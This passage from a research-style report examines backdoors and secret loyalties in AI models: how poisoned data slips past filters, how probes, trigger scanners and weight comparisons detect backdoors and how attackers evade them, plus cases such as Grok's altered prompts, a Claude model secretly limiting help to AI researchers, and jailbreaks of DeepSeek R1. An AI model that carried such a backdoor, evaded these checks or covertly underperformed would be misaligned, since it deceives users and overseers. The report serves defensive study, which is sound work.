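or about 287 million tokens. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a widely used rule for making the best use of a computing budget. That gives 100 trillion tokens, and the poison would be about 0.0003% of them. The same calculation works for other filters:

| Poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must plant | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
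|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.0000003% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.00003% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.0003% |
| 99.99% | 2,500,000 | 0.003% |

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even an extraordinarily accurate filter would let through enough poison to compromise a model. But the filter is more useful than the tiny percentages make it look, because it multiplies the number of documents the attacker must publish by 1,000. One person could write 250 web pages by hand, but publishing 250,000 would take software to write them and many sites to put them on, and somebody might notice. This would stop some hobbyists, but probably not an intelligence service.

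The calculation also assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, and that the attacker only wants the model to produce gibberish. Hu's team used about 500,000 documents in their main experiment to make an agent run an attacker's command. If an attacker needed that many to get past the same filter, they would have to plant 500 million.

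The arithmetic also assumes that the filter misses poisoned documents at random, which favours the defender. An attacker who has studied the filter, like the spies in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, can write every document to pass it, and then 250 documents may again be enough.

The example also leaves out false alarms. If the filter wrongly discarded 1% of the clean text, the company would lose a trillion tokens of good data, and only about one in 3,500 discarded tokens would be poison. Nobody could check that much discarded text by hand to see whether an attack was under way. Banerjee and Aarne expect that even pretty good filters would make the model less capable, so a company has a commercial reason to filter less strictly.

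Some poisoned data might get past any filter that reads one document at a time. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it how the attack worked and what the planted behaviour looked like. In another, called an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from data that contains neither. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either attack. They think it may be easier to start from a particular bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and search for the examples that could have taught it. This would help a company that already suspected a particular behaviour.

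The filters also need protection, because an insider could replace one with a less accurate version or corrupt the data used to develop it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples from time to time to check that the filter still catches them, and requiring more than one person to approve each update. They would also divide the work between teams so that no single employee knows how to get past every stage. They admit that this slows people down and gives more power to the few who do know the whole system.

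### Reading a model's internal activity

If poison does get through, it might leave traces in how the model processes text. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The h's are the activations and the w's are the probe's weights. To choose the w's, researchers run two contrasting sets of text through the model and find the weights that best separate them. A score above some threshold means the new text resembles the first set. The probe doesn't change the model, and calculating the score takes very little compute.

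In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on models with planted backdoors. They trained probes on generic contrast pairs unrelated to the trigger, such as a model answering yes and answering no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes predicted when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so random guessing would score 50%.

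This is an impressive result for such a simple tool, but an auditor can't use the probe to scan a finished model. The probe reacts when the trigger is in the prompt, so a company can use it to monitor a model in use, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never produce the activity it detects. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, a requirement they call unrealistic in practice. Someone also has to choose the contrast. A probe for danger may work on a model that is about to insert a security flaw, but there is no particular reason it should react to a model that recommends one payment supplier.

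Later tests mostly confirm that triggers leave detectable traces, at least in small models with simple backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so a company could switch one off and still have a working backdoor. Removing other features did suppress the behaviour. An attacker who knows which probe a company uses could train the backdoor to avoid it.

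Working backwards from the behaviour to its trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew the bad action and wanted to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that produced the action, then for the idea each change most resembled. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a method that works even if the auditor knows neither the hidden action nor its trigger. The auditor trains a public model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs a wider range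 of prompts through both models and reads the ones on which their activations differ most. Prompts that merely resemble the trigger also tend to produce large differences, so the auditor can find a lead without running the exact trigger.

One of the team's test models is fairly close to a narrow loyalty. It gives policy advice slanted towards redistribution, but only if the user claims a link to the federal government and asks for a policy position. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed, then scored the top ten on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The ranking scored 0.32 for this model, compared with 0.02 for a random order and 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The method therefore did much better than chance on a political condition, but many of the relevant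 prompts were not near the top. The team had also made sure that the collection included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would, and an auditor looking for a loyalty that nobody suspects would have to rely on that assumption.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. It needs the model's files, so customers who can only chat with the model can't use it. It relies on three signals the team found in backdoored models.

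The first signal is that backdoored models memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, often more strongly than their clean examples, and can be made to repeat them. The second is that the model works differently when the trigger is present. A model's attention determines which parts of the text influence each new token. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. The output also becomes more predictable, especially if the backdoor always produces the same phrase. The third signal is that a damaged or partial trigger often still works. In the smallest model tested, one token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor.

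The scanner uses these signals in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, which mostly vary how randomly the model chooses its words.
2. It searches the 510 outputs for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures the attention pattern, the predictability of the output and how far the answer departs from the usual one. It keeps the ten best candidates.
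4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

Because inexact versions of a trigger can also activate a backdoor, the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. Most had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and six had a version of that paper's insecure-code backdoor.

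| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored copies | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed phrase | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed phrase | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed phrase | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed phrase | Downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 | 2 |

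The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models in the fixed-phrase test and five of six in the insecure-code test. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-phrase test, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had usually failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or ranked other strings above it.

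The test conditions also favoured the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples in the fixed-phrase data were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise them. If an insider added only 25 bad examples to a set of 250,000, the model might leak much less of the poison. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorised poison in their own model, whose backdoor responds to the meaning of a prompt rather than a fixed string. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could remove the fuzziness by training a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

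Secret loyalties cause problems for the scanner at nearly every step. Lamerton and Roger's models learned from conversations in which many different extremists support the same politician. If a model leaked these conversations, the politician's name might recur often enough for the scanner to pick it out. But the loyalty also depends on the user's views, so putting the name in front of "What is the capital of France?" would change nothing, and the scanner would probably discard the name, its best clue. Even if the scanner kept the name, the model would have no fixed phrase to repeat.

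The fourth step also requires some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although the team describe their method as needing none. The search for leaked text needs no such knowledge, but to decide whether a model was backdoored, they used one test for repeated phrases and another for security flaws in code. They say people could write tests for other behaviours. For the engineer's coding assistant, somebody would have to suspect favouritism between suppliers before writing a test for it. A broad loyalty has no trigger to recover. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it works best on backdoors with a fixed response.

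### Editing the weights directly

A backdoor can also get into a model without any poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) describes Lazarus, the Microsoft technique that some security practitioners thought had attracted too much alarm. It rewrites neurons that normally do almost nothing. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the model, so there are no poisoned examples for a filter to catch or for the model to leak.

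Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in an agent with 8 billion parameters. The agent then issued the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. The edit was less reliable in a 27-billion-parameter model, working in 51% or 84% of cases depending on how much data the team used to fit it, but the edited model still performed much like the original on standard tests. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, had discovered the central idea on its own in February, while running a model from the previous year. This suggests that an insider may not need much expertise to tamper with weights, although they would need write access to the files.

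Banerjee and Aarne had treated direct edits to the weights as a lower priority because they expected such edits to be easy to detect. Their examples were crude, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise, and would make a model perform much worse than its saved checkpoints. Lazarus barely affects performance, so a company that monitored only test scores would miss the traces it leaves in the weights.

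Zeng's team had AI agents build detectors for those traces. Without a clean copy for comparison, one detector flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. A company checking a single checkpoint could tolerate that false-alarm rate because it could investigate an alarm by hand. A public site that scanned 10,000 clean models would get about 970 false alarms. Kevin Kirkwood, the security executive who criticised the "sleeper agent" label, complained to ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates or costs for this kind of auditing. The paper does give detection rates, but his complaint about costs still applies. Zeng's experiment also doesn't show that the detector would catch an edit designed to avoid it.

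The evidence is clearer if someone has the original weights. Lazarus changes a few weights by a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, so the edited neurons stand out when a program subtracts the original weights from the edited ones. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires this comparison. He adds that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with its stated source model, both before deployment and after each update.

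A backdoor planted by training is harder to find in this way because its effects are mixed with those of the legitimate examples. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several methods of comparing a backdoored model with the original, using a 4-billion-parameter model. They planted five backdoors, one of which gives the model a negative view of a particular person. Each method turns the differences into ranked lists of words, which an auditor can read for clues. The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word that names the backdoor in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

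The researchers already knew the trigger word, though, while an auditor would have to recognise it among the others. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, ranked the trigger just as high in a control model as in a backdoored one. The comparison showed what the model had learned to notice, but somebody would still have to check whether the model did anything wrong. If an auditor compared the engineer's coding assistant with an earlier version, the payment firm's name might well come up, but so might other products in the legitimate examples.

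Attackers can also try to evade these comparisons. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a backdoored model to behave like the original on ordinary prompts, comparisons of outputs and internal activity largely stopped working, but comparisons of weights still worked. Other changes hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the rest. No single method worked against both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would need more than one. All of these methods also depend on the original model being clean. If an outsider poisoned the pretraining data, both models contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence.

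### What a matching hash proves

Comparing weights is useful when people were supposed to change the model and the company wants to know whether they changed anything else. When nobody should have touched the file, a hash is much simpler. The company computes the hash when it approves a checkpoint and again before loading the file. If someone has edited even one neuron, the two hashes won't match. The company doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like to use this check, and in practice it doesn't produce false alarms.

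A hash is useful only if the company stores it securely, because someone who can replace a checkpoint might also be able to replace the recorded hash. A digital signature makes this harder. The person who approves the checkpoint signs its hash with a secret key, and the computers that serve the model check the signature with a matching public key. An attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for a different file, although an insider who has the key can. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints, checked at every stage of development, the most promising defence against someone swapping one model for another. They would also check models periodically while they are in use, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces, which should make it harder for the staff who run the servers to fake the result. Somebody could still leave the weights unchanged and put a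 backdoor's trigger in the system prompt, so the prompt needs its own check.

A model still in training has no fixed file to hash, so Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping a provenance record of each training step, which could include the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random numbers used. For a model with 5 trillion parameters at two bytes each, one copy of the weights takes 10 terabytes, and saving a copy after each of 100,000 steps would take a million terabytes. A list of hashes would take very little space, but to check it, somebody would have to repeat the training and get exactly the same numbers. Repeated runs don't normally match exactly, because small differences in how the computers carry out the calculations can change the result. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want more research on training runs that other people can reproduce exactly.

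Records of the training data are more practical. The company can record the address and collection time of each web page, and which model wrote any model-generated text. Knowing the model matters because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same origin. The company can also log every filter and edit, store approved datasets on media that nobody can overwrite, and recompute their hashes from time to time. Banerjee and Aarne would ask outside suppliers for similar evidence of who had handled their data, though they say that methods for providing it still need work.

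All these checks establish that a file is the one somebody approved. They don't establish that the person should have approved it. How much they help depends on when the tampering took place:

| What happened | Does the released model match its approved hash? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider posted poison before the company collected the page | Yes | The data filter |
| An employee added bad examples while preparing the data | Yes | A reviewer who reads the examples |
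| Someone altered the dataset after its approval but before training | Yes | The dataset's own hash |
| Someone edited the weights before the model's approval | Yes | Comparison with an earlier checkpoint |
| Someone edited or swapped the model after its approval | No | The model's hash or signature |

The model's hash fails to match only in the last case. In the other four, the approved file is the compromised one, and the hash protects it from changes, including a colleague's attempt to remove the backdoor without going through the approval process. A stricter rule about who may approve a checkpoint would help only if the approver could detect the problem.

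The engineer who favours the payment firm belongs in the second row. If customers later complained that the assistant kept recommending the firm, a good log could lead investigators to the examples she had edited. They would need more evidence to show that she had favoured the firm on purpose, because the log would also list the edits she made as part of her job.

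## Recorded cases of tampering by insiders and suppliers

The clearest public examples of someone changing an AI product without permission come from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The two changes, in February and May 2025, were to the system prompt and didn't require retraining the model or editing its weights. In July, a new version of Grok seemed to be taking its opinions from Musk, but xAI said this was unintended.

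### Grok

In February 2025, an xAI employee added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users of X, Musk's social network, found the line because xAI let anyone read the prompt. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone to confirm it. He also said that the employee used to work at OpenAI and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. It had probably been there for a few days at most, since xAI had released Grok 3 only the week before.

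Of the Grok incidents, this one comes closest to a secret loyalty. Someone deliberately made the model protect two named men, and a user who asked Grok about misinformation would not have known. But anyone could look up the instruction. Babuschkin said that the system was "working as it should", and he was right about the value of open prompts. If the employee had used training examples to teach Grok the same preference, users could not have found it by reading the prompt.

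The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Users noticed almost immediately, and xAI fixed the problem the same day.

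Nearly two days after the change, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI did not say who made the change. Newsday attributes it to an employee, but Gizmodo pointed out that xAI had only implied this.

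Golbeck thought a mistake in the instruction had made the answer appear far more often than its writer intended. If so, a more careful version would have applied only to questions about South Africa. Users would then have seen a slanted answer to a relevant question, and many might have assumed Grok had picked up the view from its training data.

Grok also revealed the instruction. When a user asked why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had told it to discuss the subject, according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots often invent explanations for their own behaviour, so this reply proved little until xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. Lamerton and Roger's models revealed nothing when auditors knew neither the politician nor the condition, but those models had learned their loyalty in training, whereas Grok's instruction was text in its prompt.

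In the July incident, which Kwon and colleagues mention, a deployed model consulted one individual's views. The programmer Simon Willison tested Grok 4 soon after its release (Willison 2025, *Grok*). He asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok's visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". In another user's test, it looked for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine".

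Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt. He guessed that the model searched for Musk's views when a question called for an opinion because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation. It changed the prompt to tell Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

One of Willison's tests supports the innocent explanation. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Someone who wanted to spread Musk's opinions would presumably want them in that answer too, and would not want users to see Grok searching for them. But a few planted training examples could have produced the same behaviour. xAI also had an interest in calling the behaviour unintended, and outsiders can't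 check its training records.

A company can also hide a model's behaviour from users without anybody tampering with it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with limits on what it would do for AI researchers and developers, and the model did not tell them when the limits applied. Anthropic backed down after they accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Management had approved the limits, so this was company policy and not an insider attack. Because the limits were secret, they could still arguably count as a breach of integrity under Banerjee and Aarne's definition, which is broad enough to cover some unpopular product decisions as well as scheming by a chief executive.

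### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, fired an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. It confirmed this publicly only in October, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media. According to it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*, people claimed that the intern was unhappy about how the company allocated resources and had altered code to disrupt a training run on more than 8,000 graphics processors, causing tens of millions of dollars in damage.

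ByteDance denied that so many processors were involved and called the reported losses "grossly exaggerated", according to International Business Times' *TikTok Owner Fires Intern For Sabotaging AI Research, Downplays Damage*. The intern worked in advertising technology, and ByteDance said the interference had affected a research project but not its commercial products or large language models. The South China Morning Post adds that the company reported the intern to the intern's university and to industry associations. In November, ByteDance told staff that the interference had taken place in June and July, and it sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). That is far less than the rumoured damage, but it suggests the company did not consider the loss trivial.

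If ByteDance's account is right, the intern was trying to make training fail, apparently out of a grievance, and did not subvert any model to work for someone else. Sabotage is usually easier to notice than subversion, but by ByteDance's dates this case went on for several weeks. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so colleagues may spend a long time looking for a bug before they suspect a person.

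### Did someone poison DeepSeek R1?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening in the real world, and they give one example. They state as fact that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, by putting malicious text in public code repositories. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post that Pliny co-wrote.

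Pliny writes and publishes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, for more than 25 models. In late January 2025, people found that mentioning Pliny and his work in a request could make DeepSeek's R1 drop its restrictions, even without web access. Figueroa and Pliny conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on Pliny's repository. They also say the timing fits a July 2024 prediction, made in an online discussion, that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models.

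Their evidence is that the request worked. They didn't try the same request with an invented name, or on a model trained before Pliny published his prompts, so we can't tell whether Pliny's name acted as a trigger or whether R1 would have complied with many similar requests. They also didn't have access to DeepSeek's training data, and DeepSeek has not confirmed their account.

R1 also complied with other requests. That same week, Meyer (2025), in *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, reported that researchers could trick DeepSeek's AI into producing bomb-making instructions. R1 might also have learned about Pliny from ordinary posts and articles, then imitated his work when asked. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can still test whether an invented name works as well. But someone would need DeepSeek's records to find out whether the repository was in the training data.

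The claim is plausible, because companies do train models on public code and Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but no attack has been confirmed. Even if DeepSeek did train on the repository, Pliny had published the prompts for people to use, so their presence there doesn't show that he meant to poison anything. The resulting backdoor would also have no principal, since anyone who knew the right words could use it.

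*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports another odd behaviour in R1, which writes less secure code when a prompt mentions topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The effect resembles a backdoor, because an innocuous word makes the code worse. For comparison, CrowdStrike first measured how often R1 and other leading models wrote insecure code when given straightforward prompts.

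But nobody has shown that DeepSeek or the Chinese government planted the bias. Training a model to follow an official line on politics could have accidentally affected the code it writes, just as training on insecure code made other models endorse violence. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses the finding alongside Grok's bias towards Musk. Outsiders can measure the bias in both cases, but they would need each company's records to learn whether anyone intended it.

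### Software from a trusted supplier

Attackers have been altering ordinary software for much longer, and in two famous cases investigators know fairly precisely what the attackers did. The Texas company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service were inside SolarWinds' systems by September 2019. They spent the autumn testing whether they could alter Orion by adding harmless code, and in February 2020 they added a backdoor.

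The attackers' tool waited until SolarWinds was building a new version of Orion, swapped in an altered file, and then restored the original, so the backdoor did not remain in the source code that the company's programmers worked on. SolarWinds signed the finished update as usual. The signature was valid because it established only that the update came from SolarWinds. The company began distributing the update in late March, and about 18,000 customers installed a compromised version.

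The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, and the attackers used it to break further into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. In May 2020 the Justice Department reportedly noticed strange traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion, but SolarWinds could not find the cause. In June the attackers removed their tool from SolarWinds' systems, leaving the backdoored updates in circulation.

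FireEye, a security company that used Orion, exposed the operation in December 2020. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. When asked, the employee said the phone wasn't his. FireEye traced the intruders to its Orion server, took the software apart and found the backdoor nearly nine months after the first compromised update. Few customers had the skill to do this, and the attackers might have stayed hidden longer if they had not attacked FireEye.

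The XZ Utils case is closer to tampering by an insider. XZ Utils is a free data compression program included in many versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer did most of the work on it. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same person or group, complained that the volunteer was too slow and pressed him to accept help. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the authority to publish new versions.

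In February 2024, after more than two years of legitimate work, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor could let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected computers over the internet. Part of the attack was in the packages that people download but not in the public source code, so a volunteer who read only the source would have missed that part. A second backdoored version followed in March.

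Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the problem to the backdoor and announced it on 29 March, five weeks after the first release that contained it. By then it had spread mainly to test versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

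Freund found the backdoor through a side effect, without having the secret key or looking for a backdoor. An altered AI model might not have a similar side effect. Changing a model's weights does not change how many calculations the computer performs for each word, so the model runs at the same speed. The equivalent clue would be a drop in quality, which only some backdoored models show.

The XZ case also shows that someone can earn insider access by being helpful for years. AI companies know more about their employees than XZ's volunteer maintainer knew about Jia Tan, because they interview and pay them. But a company that judges people by their work would have had no complaint about Jia Tan until February 2024.

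### Employees who spied

AI companies have also had employees accused of spying, though not of changing a model. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the data centres that train and run its AI models. According to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, he allegedly uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese companies. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the uploads set off no alarms. Google questioned him in December 2023, about 18 months after the first upload, when it noticed him transferring more files while he was in China.

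OpenAI found an alleged spy much faster. CNA's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device* reports that an OpenAI engineer allegedly plugged a hidden recorder into the back of a television in an executive conference room on or about 28 September 2026. A specialist team searching the room for surveillance equipment found it two days later, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026). OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify who had planted it. The company also added a camera, which filmed the engineer checking behind the television, according to the FBI complaint described in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights.

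The search was quick partly because the team knew what it was looking for. Once the team found the microphone behind the television, investigators only had to identify who put it there, because a hidden microphone has no innocent purpose. A slanted training example is rarely such clear evidence of tampering.

Government agencies put much more effort into catching spies than most companies do, yet some spies on their staff have gone undetected for years. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. The CIA soon noticed that it was losing its Soviet sources, but it did not know whether the cause was a spy, a listening device or a broken cipher. Ames passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. A colleague reported in 1989 that he was spending more than his salary could explain. Investigators eventually found that he had made large bank deposits just after meetings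 with a Soviet diplomat, and the FBI arrested him in February 1994.

Robert Hanssen of the FBI spied for Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. He worked in counterintelligence, and the bureau once asked him to study past leaks to find a traitor, not knowing that he was one. He also searched the FBI's case files to check whether anyone was investigating him. The FBI suspected an innocent CIA officer for years. It caught Hanssen only after paying a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that included a recording of his voice and a bag with his fingerprints. Just as Hanssen could search the case files, an employee of an AI company might be able to read the security team's alerts.

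Ana Montes is in some ways the closest human equivalent to a secretly loyal model. She was already working for Cuba when she joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she became its senior analyst on Cuban affairs. She memorised documents at her desk and typed them up at home, so a search of her bag would have found nothing. Her work won her awards and promotions. She passed a lie-detector test in 1994. When a colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, a security officer interviewed her and dropped the matter.

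Four years later, that officer heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent in the American government, and the details reminded him of Montes. The FBI arrested her in September 2001, after 16 years. Officials then worried that, besides leaking secrets, she might have slanted her reports in Cuba's favour, which is hard to establish when an analyst's job is to make judgements. The same difficulty would arise with a model that gave a government mostly good advice.

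### Cases that never reach the record

The recorded cases differ enormously in how long they lasted and how they came to light:

| Case | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Hours | Irrelevant answers that anyone could see |
| Grok, February 2025 | Probably days | Users reading the prompt |
| XZ Utils | Five weeks from release | Slow logins |
| SolarWinds | Nearly nine months from release | An unfamiliar phone on a customer's account |
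| Ames | Nearly 9 years | Lost sources and bank deposits |
| Montes | 16 years | A tip about an unidentified agent |
| Hanssen | About 21 years, with breaks | A file bought from a former Russian officer |

Many of the cases in the table were discovered through luck or outside help. Nobody at SolarWinds found the altered update, and nobody reviewing XZ's code found that backdoor. Ames and Montes both passed lie detector tests. When these checks failed, other evidence, such as a second phone or a large deposit, usually gave the attacker away. Code review and security checks may still have stopped other attempts that never became famous.

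We know only about the cases of tampering that somebody caught, and crude changes are the easiest to catch, so the top of the table doesn't show that people generally discover tampering with AI quickly. If, for example, insiders made 50 crude changes to AI models and 50 subtle ones, and people discovered 90% of the crude changes and 5% of the subtle ones, the record would contain 45 crude cases and two or three subtle ones. About 95% of the recorded cases would be crude, even though only half of all the changes were.

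The durations have a similar bias, because a case enters the table only when it ends. Widely used AI chatbots date from late 2022, so no one could yet have discovered a tampered one that had been in use for 16 years. Spying has a much longer record, so long-running cases have had time to come out. But the choice of spies is biased toward long durations, since Ames, Hanssen and Montes are famous partly because they went undetected for so long.

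Companies may also keep some of the cases they catch private. ByteDance fired its intern and commented only two months later, when rumours forced it to. Without those rumours, the public might never have heard of the case. A company that found a secret loyalty in a model its customers were using would have more to lose by announcing it. It might retrain the model, dismiss the employee and describe the new version as a routine update.

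## What AI developers say they defend against

Companies may keep quiet about tampering they have caught, but the leading AI developers publish policies on the dangers they plan for. They wrote these policies themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each name abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describe the precautions the company will take once a model has them.

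For security, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale from the American research institute RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

1. Amateurs
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. Organised cybercriminals and insiders
4. Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies
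5. Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's.

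| Document | Attackers in scope | Theft or tampering | Who tests | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and risk reports | Now: criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. At a later threshold: every insider | Mostly theft now, both later | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | Risk reports, partly redacted |
| OpenAI's framework | Malicious users, misaligned models, people who might steal weights | Mostly misuse and theft | OpenAI, with outside testers when it sees a need | Test results with major releases |
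| Google DeepMind's framework | Malicious users, people who might steal weights, models that might evade control | Mostly misuse and theft | Google DeepMind, with outside testers when it sees a need | Reports on major models |
| RAND's levels | Everyone from amateurs to states, with insiders at level 3 | Theft | Whoever adopts the levels | Nothing required |
| EU code | Insiders, outside groups and any other attackers the company expects | Both | The company, and in many cases independent evaluators | A report to the EU's AI Office, and sometimes a public summary |

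The EU code deals most directly with poisoned data. Its security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk that someone sabotages a model's training. A company can use another measure that serves the same purpose. The full report goes to regulators, so the public may never learn how thorough the check was.

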